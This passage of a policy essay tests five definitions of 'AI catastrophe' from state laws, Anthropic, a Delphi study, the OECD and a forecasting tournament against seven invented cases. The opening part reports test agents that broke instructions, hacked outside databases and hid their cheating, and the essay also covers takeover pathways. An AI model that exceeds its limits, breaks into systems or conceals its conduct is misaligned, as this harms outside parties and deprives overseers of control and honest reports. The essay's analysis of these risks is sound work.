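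People set the task, and the agents went far beyond it. The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that there is "little evidence" that the agents acted "of their own volition", and attributes the behaviour to decisions that people made. Training had rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, kept them in a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately turned off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products.

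Christiano draws a much more alarming conclusion. According to Christiano and Wiblin, he thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

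The two readings disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. The Breakthrough Journal essay accepts that the agents violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. It explains how training led to this behaviour, but that doesn't show the behaviour was under control. If a guard dog bites a neighbour because its owner rewarded aggression and left the gate open, the owner is to blame, but the dog was still out of control.

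OpenAI turned off safeguards and left its test environment poorly secured, so it can't reasonably deny responsibility for the result. Those choices matter a great deal for deciding who should pay and what to fix, but less for deciding whether people were in control during the attack. The company needed about a week to identify its own agents, which is strong evidence that people weren't in control.

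The Breakthrough Journal essay also points out that every prominent incident of this kind involved models in settings designed to test their limits, and none involved a commercial model with reasonable safeguards. This is a fair reason not to expect the same behaviour from a chatbot on someone's phone. It is less reassuring about the tests themselves, because Hugging Face's computers weren't part of the test environment. That breach wasn't the only one. According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents built by four companies, including OpenAI, got into hundreds of computer systems belonging to businesses and public bodies in the United States and Australia in 2026.

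Suppose the agents had instead broken into a hospital network and 60 patients had died. This might not count as an AI catastrophe on a narrow view that requires an AI system to invent its own purpose, because the agents were pursuing a high score in a test that people had set. It would count if the narrow view required only a loss of control. It would probably also fall within SB 53, since the agents had evaded their developer's control. People who hold the narrow view therefore need to define "on its own" before they can apply their view to the most relevant event so far.

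### Whether intention matters

People can see that an AI agent has gone outside the limits they set for it without knowing whether it has intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions at all. That disagreement would be a serious problem for a definition that depended on what AI systems want, because a state emergency office can't wait for philosophers to settle it.

Bostrom's paperclip story doesn't require malice either. The AI in it is equally dangerous whether it "wants" paperclips or only acts as if it does.

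Intention still matters under SB 53's clause on unsupervised crime, which covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. In California, murder generally requires malice, and theft requires an intent to steal. Suppose an unsupervised AI system that sets drug doses makes an arithmetic error and kills 60 patients. A nurse who made the same honest mistake wouldn't be a murderer, so the deaths would probably fall outside this clause. The legislature's findings mention malfunctions, but these deaths might fall outside its whole definition, because the system gave no help with a weapon and arguably never evaded anyone's control.

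The Breakthrough Journal essay also calls the concept of "misalignment", the usual term for AI systems pursuing goals other than the ones people intended, incoherent. It objects that people apply the term both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to a model that disobeys an instruction not to hack a website. The contradiction mostly disappears once someone specifies whose instructions they mean. A chatbot that helps terrorists obeys its users but breaks its developer's rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face disobeyed OpenAI, which was both their developer and their user.

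Analysts can classify a harm without considering the AI system's intentions if they determine whether people meant to cause the harm and whether the system stayed within the limits set by the people directing it.

| | The AI system stayed within its users' limits | The AI system exceeded its users' limits |
|---|---|---|
| People meant to cause the harm | A chatbot helps the group in the port city | Criminals aim an agent at one bank, and it spreads to hospitals |
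| Nobody meant to cause the harm | A pathogen escapes from a vaccine laboratory that used AI | Agents in a test break into another company |

The narrow view covers the right-hand column, and a definition restricted to misuse covers the top row. Neither covers the vaccine laboratory or the layoffs, where employers knew that people would lose their jobs but didn't want anyone to die. An official can fill in the table from instructions, logs and contracts. Officials will sometimes find it hard to establish what a user permitted, especially if the instructions were vague, but that is easier than establishing whether a machine has a will.

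This approach also leaves room for harm without a clear culprit. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* describes an article in which the AI researcher Toby Walsh ranks five scenarios by plausibility. He considers it most probable that AI speeds up humanity's self-destruction through job losses, misinformation, political polarisation and the replacement of friendships with artificial companions. This scenario involves no terrorist or runaway system, so if Walsh is right, people who argue only about misuse and loss of control are leaving out the most likely route to disaster.

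### Counting the ways it could happen

RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, reports that a 2026 review screened 3,184 documents and found 58 that described at least one complete path to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. The reviewers drew 95 paths from these documents and sorted them into eight families and three larger groups.

In the first group, AI gradually takes control of the future, either through a takeover by one uncontrolled system, several independent systems or a coordinated group, or through people handing over their authority. In the second group, power ends up with a few people, through an AI-supported totalitarian regime or through inequality as workers lose their jobs. In the third, AI increases people's ability to cause destruction, through dangerous inventions or automated war.

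RBC-Ukraine gives 60 pathways for the first group, 1 for the second and 3 for the third. These add up to 64, which is 31 short of the full 95. The figure for the second group is particularly doubtful, because that group contains two families and a single pathway can't easily belong to both. A Russian-language article, *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ* ("95 scenarios of catastrophe because of AI"), also gives 60 and 1, so the mistake may come from material that both outlets used.

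If each pathway belongs to one group and the figure of 60 is right, AI takes control in 60 of the 95 pathways, or about 63%. If the figures of 1 and 3 are right instead, AI takes control in 91 of them, or about 96%. Pathways in which AI takes control are the largest group in either case, but these reports don't support an exact division between AI and human actors.

The numbers also reflect what researchers write about more than what is likely to happen. RBC-Ukraine reports the reviewers' warning that the number of scenarios in a category doesn't indicate how probable they are. The review is probably the one described in *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, since RBC-Ukraine names an MIT FutureTech researcher as a co-author. That project took its first documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website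 where researchers discuss how to control AI systems. A search of those sources will find many scenarios of AI takeover, while a search of journals on terrorism or military history might find more about misuse by people.

AI models give similar answers when researchers ask them directly, but this is weak confirmation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause, ahead of competitive pressures, organisational failures and malicious use. The models learned from human writing, including writing about AI takeover, so their answers are far from independent.

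Even the review's first group doesn't exactly match the narrow view, because it includes cases where people gradually hand over authority. For example, each minister who lets an AI system set a budget may get exactly the budget she asked for. No system exceeds its limits, but people eventually can't take back control of the decisions.

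## Applying five definitions to seven cases

A complete definition of AI catastrophe combines choices about severity, kind of harm, time span and cause, so an event can meet one part of it and fail another. Seven invented cases show how the parts work together:

1. Pathogen: a group releases a pathogen with an AI model's expert help, and 3,000 people die.
2. Payments: an AI agent, unprompted, stops a country's payments for five days, at a cost of $40 billion in output.
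3. Layoffs: AI replaces 12 million American workers in three years, and unemployment rises from 4% to 11%.
4. Coup: a leader uses AI to seize power, and 30 people die.
5. Chatbot: 70 people die separately over two years, and investigators link every death to the same chatbot.
6. Handover: over 30 years, institutions hand decisions to AI until people can't take them back.
7. War: officers approve a strike that an AI system recommended, and a million people die in the war that follows.

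The five definitions are the one shared by California, New York and Illinois law, Anthropic's 2023 wording, the top level of the severity scale in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the OECD's "AI disaster", and the forecasting tournament's test of a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The New York and Illinois acts both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the answers for state law will apply in all three states from that date.

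The answers below assume that every model is a frontier model, that the group with the pathogen couldn't have found the advice elsewhere, and that nobody suffers harm beyond what a case describes or plainly implies. State law defines a risk, so its column shows whether that risk would have come true in each case. The Delphi scale measures only severity and sets no standard for how much AI must contribute.

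| Case | State laws | Anthropic 2023 | Delphi scale | OECD disaster | Tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pathogen | Yes | Arguable | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Payments | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes | No |
| 3. Layoffs | No | No | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| 4. Coup | No | No | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| 5. Chatbot | No | No | No | Arguable | No |
| 6. Handover | No | No | Arguable | Arguable | No |
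| 7. War | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | No |

The five definitions disagree on all seven cases, and 12 of the 35 answers are arguable. Only the tournament's test gives a clear answer for every case, and the answer is always no. The war's death toll would have to be 820 times as high to meet that test.

Such a strict test has a large effect on forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, while the experts in their own Delphi study gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by then if governments and companies carried on as before. The definition explains only part of that gap, because these experts were specialists in AI risk, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

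### People between the AI and the deaths

The pathogen and the war both kill enough people to meet Anthropic's threshold of "thousands of deaths", but both cases are arguable because the definition also requires that a model "directly caused" the harm. The pathogen most naturally counts, since the policy was partly about misuse. In the war, officers approved the strike, and then at least two governments chose to fight on. Kasirzadeh says the wording overlooks this kind of indirect causation. Someone could consistently count the pathogen and leave out the war.

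The war might also fail the requirement that the harm wouldn't have occurred without the model, because the general staff might already have planned the strike the AI recommended.

The officers' approval is the main obstacle to applying the state law, because the relevant clause covers only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight". If each officer had 20 seconds per target and approved every recommendation for a month, a lawyer could argue that the oversight wasn't meaningful. The lawyer would still have to show that a human who did what the AI did would have committed murder or another listed crime, which is hard when the AI only made a recommendation. If American forces carried out the strike lawfully, the exclusion for federal activity would apply however weak the oversight was. The state definition therefore probably doesn't cover the million deaths in the war, although it clearly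 covers the 3,000 deaths from the pathogen.

On the Delphi scale, a war that kills up to a million people is "severe" by its death toll, and one that kills more is catastrophic. Historians' estimates of war deaths often differ by hundreds of thousands, so a death count could not reliably show which side of the line this war falls on. It still counts as catastrophic, because a war of that size would almost certainly destroy more than $100 billion of property. The pathogen's 3,000 deaths are also "severe". The port-city outbreak killed 1,000 fewer people, but it is catastrophic because it cost $300 billion.

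### A five-day outage

The payments case has the clearest causal link to AI of the seven, because an AI agent stopped the payments by itself and nothing would have happened without it. The case falls short of Anthropic's definition only on size, since "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion and this case involved $40 billion.

The case probably also meets the state laws' conditions on conduct, either as an unsupervised cyberattack or as an escape from the user's control. It is less clear whether it meets the condition on harm, because lost output probably doesn't count as lost property. But the threshold is only $1 billion, so the case would qualify if slightly more than a fortieth of the loss were spoiled food and other ruined goods.

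A loss of $40 billion falls between the Delphi scale's levels for "severe" losses ($10 billion) and "catastrophic" losses ($100 billion). An expert could round it either way, because it is closer to the severe level in dollars but closer to the catastrophic level in proportion. It is four times $10 billion, while $100 billion is only two and a half times $40 billion. The scale's entry for infrastructure is a better guide. Under that entry, a national collapse is "severe" and only a continental or global one is "catastrophic", so the case probably falls short of catastrophic.

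The payments outage meets the OECD's definition. It qualifies as financial harm, and a society that can't make payments for most of a week is clearly disrupted, with its ability to cope under strain. Perset and Aranda note that some countries count the financial system as critical infrastructure, but the outage doesn't qualify under the critical infrastructure clause, because a serious incident under that clause has to be irreversible and payments resumed after five days.

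### Twelve million lost jobs

The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment of seven percentage points is about 12 million people. If each of them loses $50,000 in pay, the total is

12,000,000 × $50,000 = $600 billion a year

At that rate, lost pay reaches $100 billion in two months and $200 billion in four. If the layoffs come at a steady pace, an average of 6 million people are out of work over the three years, and their lost pay totals $900 billion. These figures don't subtract unemployment benefits, or the savings employers keep or pass on to customers.

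The layoffs don't qualify as a catastrophe under the state laws, and wouldn't even if the loss were ten times as large. Future wages probably aren't property, the layoffs aren't a single incident, and replacing a worker isn't on the list of conduct the laws cover.

Anthropic's definition also excludes the layoffs, although $600 billion is well above the damage figure it gives as an example. The harm has to come from "an AI model", and thousands of employers would be using many different ones. If one model disappeared, most of its customers would switch to another, so no single model is a but-for cause. If the policy had referred to "AI models", all of them together would pass the but-for test, and whether the layoffs qualify would be arguable. The employers' decisions would still count against calling the harm direct.

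The $600 billion loss is six times the Delphi scale's $100 billion threshold. But the scale's description of this level is "economic collapse", and $600 billion is about 2% of annual US output. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, and most people remember those periods as a deep recession and an emergency rather than a collapse. An expert who goes by the dollar threshold would answer yes, but one who goes by the description would probably answer no.

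These layoffs, like the four-year ones, can be a serious incident under the OECD's definition. To be a disaster, they must also test the country's capacity to cope and disrupt how society functions. Unemployment of 11% would test state budgets and benefit offices, though the country has got through worse. It is harder to say whether a society has stopped functioning normally when 89% of its workforce still has a job.

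### Power that people can't take back

The coup kills too few people to meet any of the death thresholds. State law also counts serious injuries, so 21 of them would bring the total from 30 to 51, enough to meet its threshold. The AI would still have to do one of the things the law lists, and a leader who directs every step is supervising it closely.

The Delphi scale rates an "authoritarian takeover" as severe and "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic. The difference is whether the regime can ever end, which nobody knows on the day of the coup. But the scale rates harm to privacy separately, and there a "total surveillance state" is catastrophic however long it lasts. A leader who used AI to watch everyone could therefore reach the top level within months.

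Under the OECD's definition, the deaths and the loss of rights make the coup a serious incident. Whether it is also a disaster depends on what it means for a society to cope. The courts and the army failed to stop the takeover, but hospitals and shops may work as before. Perset and Aranda also let each jurisdiction set its own threshold for severity, so the new government could be the one that classifies the coup.

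The handover is even harder to classify. It kills nobody and destroys nothing, so it doesn't meet the definitions in the state laws or Anthropic's. Saeri and colleagues include loss of human agency among their 24 risks and describe it partly as people delegating key decisions to AI, but none of the ten kinds of harm on their scale covers it. An expert rating it would have to treat it as a form of "global democratic collapse" and decide how much of a 30-year process belongs in a five-year forecast.

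The OECD's definition allows a disaster to be a long series of events, but it has to disrupt society, and handing over decisions might make daily life run more smoothly. The best argument for still counting the handover as a disaster is that people who can't take decisions back have lost their capacity to cope with whatever goes wrong next.

Researchers disagree about whether a handover like this is a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Ord, count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and puts gradual disempowerment in a different branch from catastrophes that strike a whole civilisation. By contrast, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) assumes that a superintelligence's decisive advantage over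 humanity is not itself a major global catastrophe, and that one occurs only if the AI uses the advantage to cause it. The paper makes this assumption so that its analysis is possible, and doesn't defend it. The assumption also doesn't quite fit the handover, because an AI system could have a decisive advantage and still leave people in charge.

### Seventy separate deaths

Each chatbot death is a separate event, so under state law the largest single incident has one victim. The combined deaths would pass California's threshold but not the threshold of 100 in the first version of New York's law. They still wouldn't qualify in California, because a chatbot that encourages a despairing user isn't helping with a weapon or escaping anyone's control, and probably isn't committing one of the listed crimes.

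On the Delphi scale, 70 deaths are "small-scale casualties", two levels below catastrophic. The OECD counts a single death as a serious incident, and harm to mental health counts too. To be a disaster under the OECD's definition, an event also has to disrupt a community. Perset and Aranda use "community" for people who live in one place or who share a characteristic or an activity. If all 70 victims had gone to schools in one small town, the deaths would surely be a disaster there. If they lived all over the country, calling the deaths a disaster would require arguing that the chatbot's users are a community and that the deaths disrupted it.

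### What goes wrong

Several answers depend on a single word in the definition. The Illinois General Assembly has considered three descriptions of the same kind of loss. The act that became law covers damage to, or loss of, "property". A rival bill also covered damage to "rights in money", and a third bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered damage to "rights in property".

The rival wording's reference to money means it could cover the payments case even if every warehouse stayed full and no food spoiled. Depositors have a right to withdraw their money on demand, and the agent blocked that right for five days. If interest at 5% a year is a fair measure of the damage, freezing $1.5 trillion of deposits for five days costs about $1 billion. A country that loses $40 billion of output in five days must normally produce at least $8 billion a day, or about $2.9 trillion a year,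 and its banks probably hold more than $1.5 trillion in deposits.

Sometimes a change of wording should change the answer. "Takeover" and "lock-in" differ by one word on the Delphi scale, but the words mark a real difference in whether people can recover. The answer shouldn't depend on whether a definition says "an AI model" or "AI models", because that choice makes no difference to people who have lost their jobs. A drafter can find such problems early by replacing each key word with a near-synonym and testing the same cases again.

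A rule that assesses each incident separately can also miss a large total harm. Suppose the agent had caused 40 short outages, each destroying exactly $1 billion of property. State law requires more than $1 billion from one incident, so none of the 40 would count. This could happen without anyone planning it, but the developer makes the first decision about what an incident is, and it has an interest in counting 40 small ones instead of one large one. A law could add up all the harm that the same flaw causes within a year. That would cover the 40 outages, but the chatbot deaths would still fail the condition on conduct.

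Some events can't be classified in time. Under the Illinois act, a developer's 72-hour report must explain why the incident qualifies. In the payments case, that deadline could pass while payments were still down and before anyone had counted the losses. The developer may amend the report later as facts emerge, but that doesn't help in the chatbot case, where 70 doctors or coroners might each see one death and have no reason to report anything. The state's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2029.

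The war and the coup take longer to classify. On the day of the strike, nobody has died in the war yet, and it may take decades to learn whether a dictatorship is permanent. The handover, by definition, can be classified with certainty only when it is too late for people to act on the answer.

The five definitions' most serious fault is that the layoffs, the coup and the handover don't clearly meet any of them, although each affects far more people than the pathogen kills. This gap is justified in the state laws and Anthropic's policy, since they cover what developers can guard against. It is more of a problem in the tournament, because its questions about existential catastrophe covered only extinction and mass death, which leaves out a permanent dictatorship or a peaceful handover. Using the tournament's forecasts as an estimate of all existential risk from AI therefore omits some of that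 risk.

### Three entries instead of one label

Officials could avoid some of these faults by recording severity, kind of harm and AI's role separately. The Delphi scale partly does this, with a column for each kind of harm, but the experts then had to combine the columns into one rating for each risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a theoretical reason to keep them separate, at least for the worst outcomes. It argues that existential catastrophe is a family of endpoints that a single scale of damage represents badly.

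The seven cases would look like this:

| Case | Severity | Kind of harm | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pathogen | 3,000 deaths | Infection | Gave attackers expert help they couldn't find elsewhere |
| 2. Payments | $40 billion of output in five days | Loss of an essential service, since restored | Acted without instructions |
| 3. Layoffs | 12 million jobs, $600 billion in pay a year before benefits | Loss of work and income | Many systems did what employers wanted |
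| 4. Coup | 30 deaths, one country, duration unknown | Loss of political rights, violence | Did what the leader wanted |
| 5. Chatbot | 70 deaths in two years | Separate deaths of users | One chatbot, contribution uncertain |
| 6. Handover | Whole population, no known deaths, irreversible | Loss of control over decisions | Many systems received authority lawfully |
| 7. War | About 1 million deaths | War | Recommended a strike that officers approved |

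Each user can then apply its own definition of catastrophe to the same records, without having to persuade others to change theirs. A state emergency office could search for cases with more than 50 casualties in which a model helped with a weapon or acted without instructions, and would find the pathogen case. A labour department could search for lost work and find the layoffs case.

California could add the three entries to its existing incident report form. The state's law, which AGORA reproduces, already requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The last item covers only a small part of AI's role. The state would also have to accept reports from hospitals, banks and labour offices, because developers see only some of the harm.

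Separate entries make a change of wording much less disruptive. If Illinois replaced "property" with "rights in money", officials could search their old records again, and the payments case might now qualify without a new investigation. Separate entries also make it easier to see harm that arrives in small pieces, because each record lists the model and an analyst can add up the 70 deaths. Entries can be filled in at different times, so a hospital could record the first deaths from the pathogen immediately and leave AI's role as "unknown" until someone had read the developer's logs.

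The 30-year handover is still hard to record because no event prompts anyone to open a record. A ministry could address this by trying once a year to work for a week without its AI systems. If it failed, officials would record the failure, even though nobody had been hurt. These tests would have to start early in the 30 years, while a failure could still lead to a change.

The three entries don't show how much one kind of harm matters compared with another. Saeri and colleagues raise this problem when they ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Recording the harms doesn't require an answer, but a government needs one if it has only enough money to prepare for either a pathogen or a coup.

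AI's role will probably remain the most disputed entry. In the war case, officers approved the strike, but they may not have had the time and information to refuse. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' disagreements about who was responsible for a risk were largely about values, including how to weigh immediate causes against distant ones. Even if more evidence showed how long the officers took, people could still disagree about whether the AI, the officers or the governments mattered most.

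The kinds of harm overlap too. In the Delphi study, an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Officials could list the pathogen under several kinds of harm, as long as its 3,000 deaths were counted only once in any total.

The record also depends on who fills in the form. A developer might describe its model's role as vaguely as possible, and the leader of a successful coup would control the office that keeps the records. Independent investigators would help with the first problem, and a copy held abroad might help with the second. Even an accurate record can't replace a legal threshold, because a court has to decide whether to impose a fine. The legislature would still have to choose which combinations of severity, harm and role lead to a fine.
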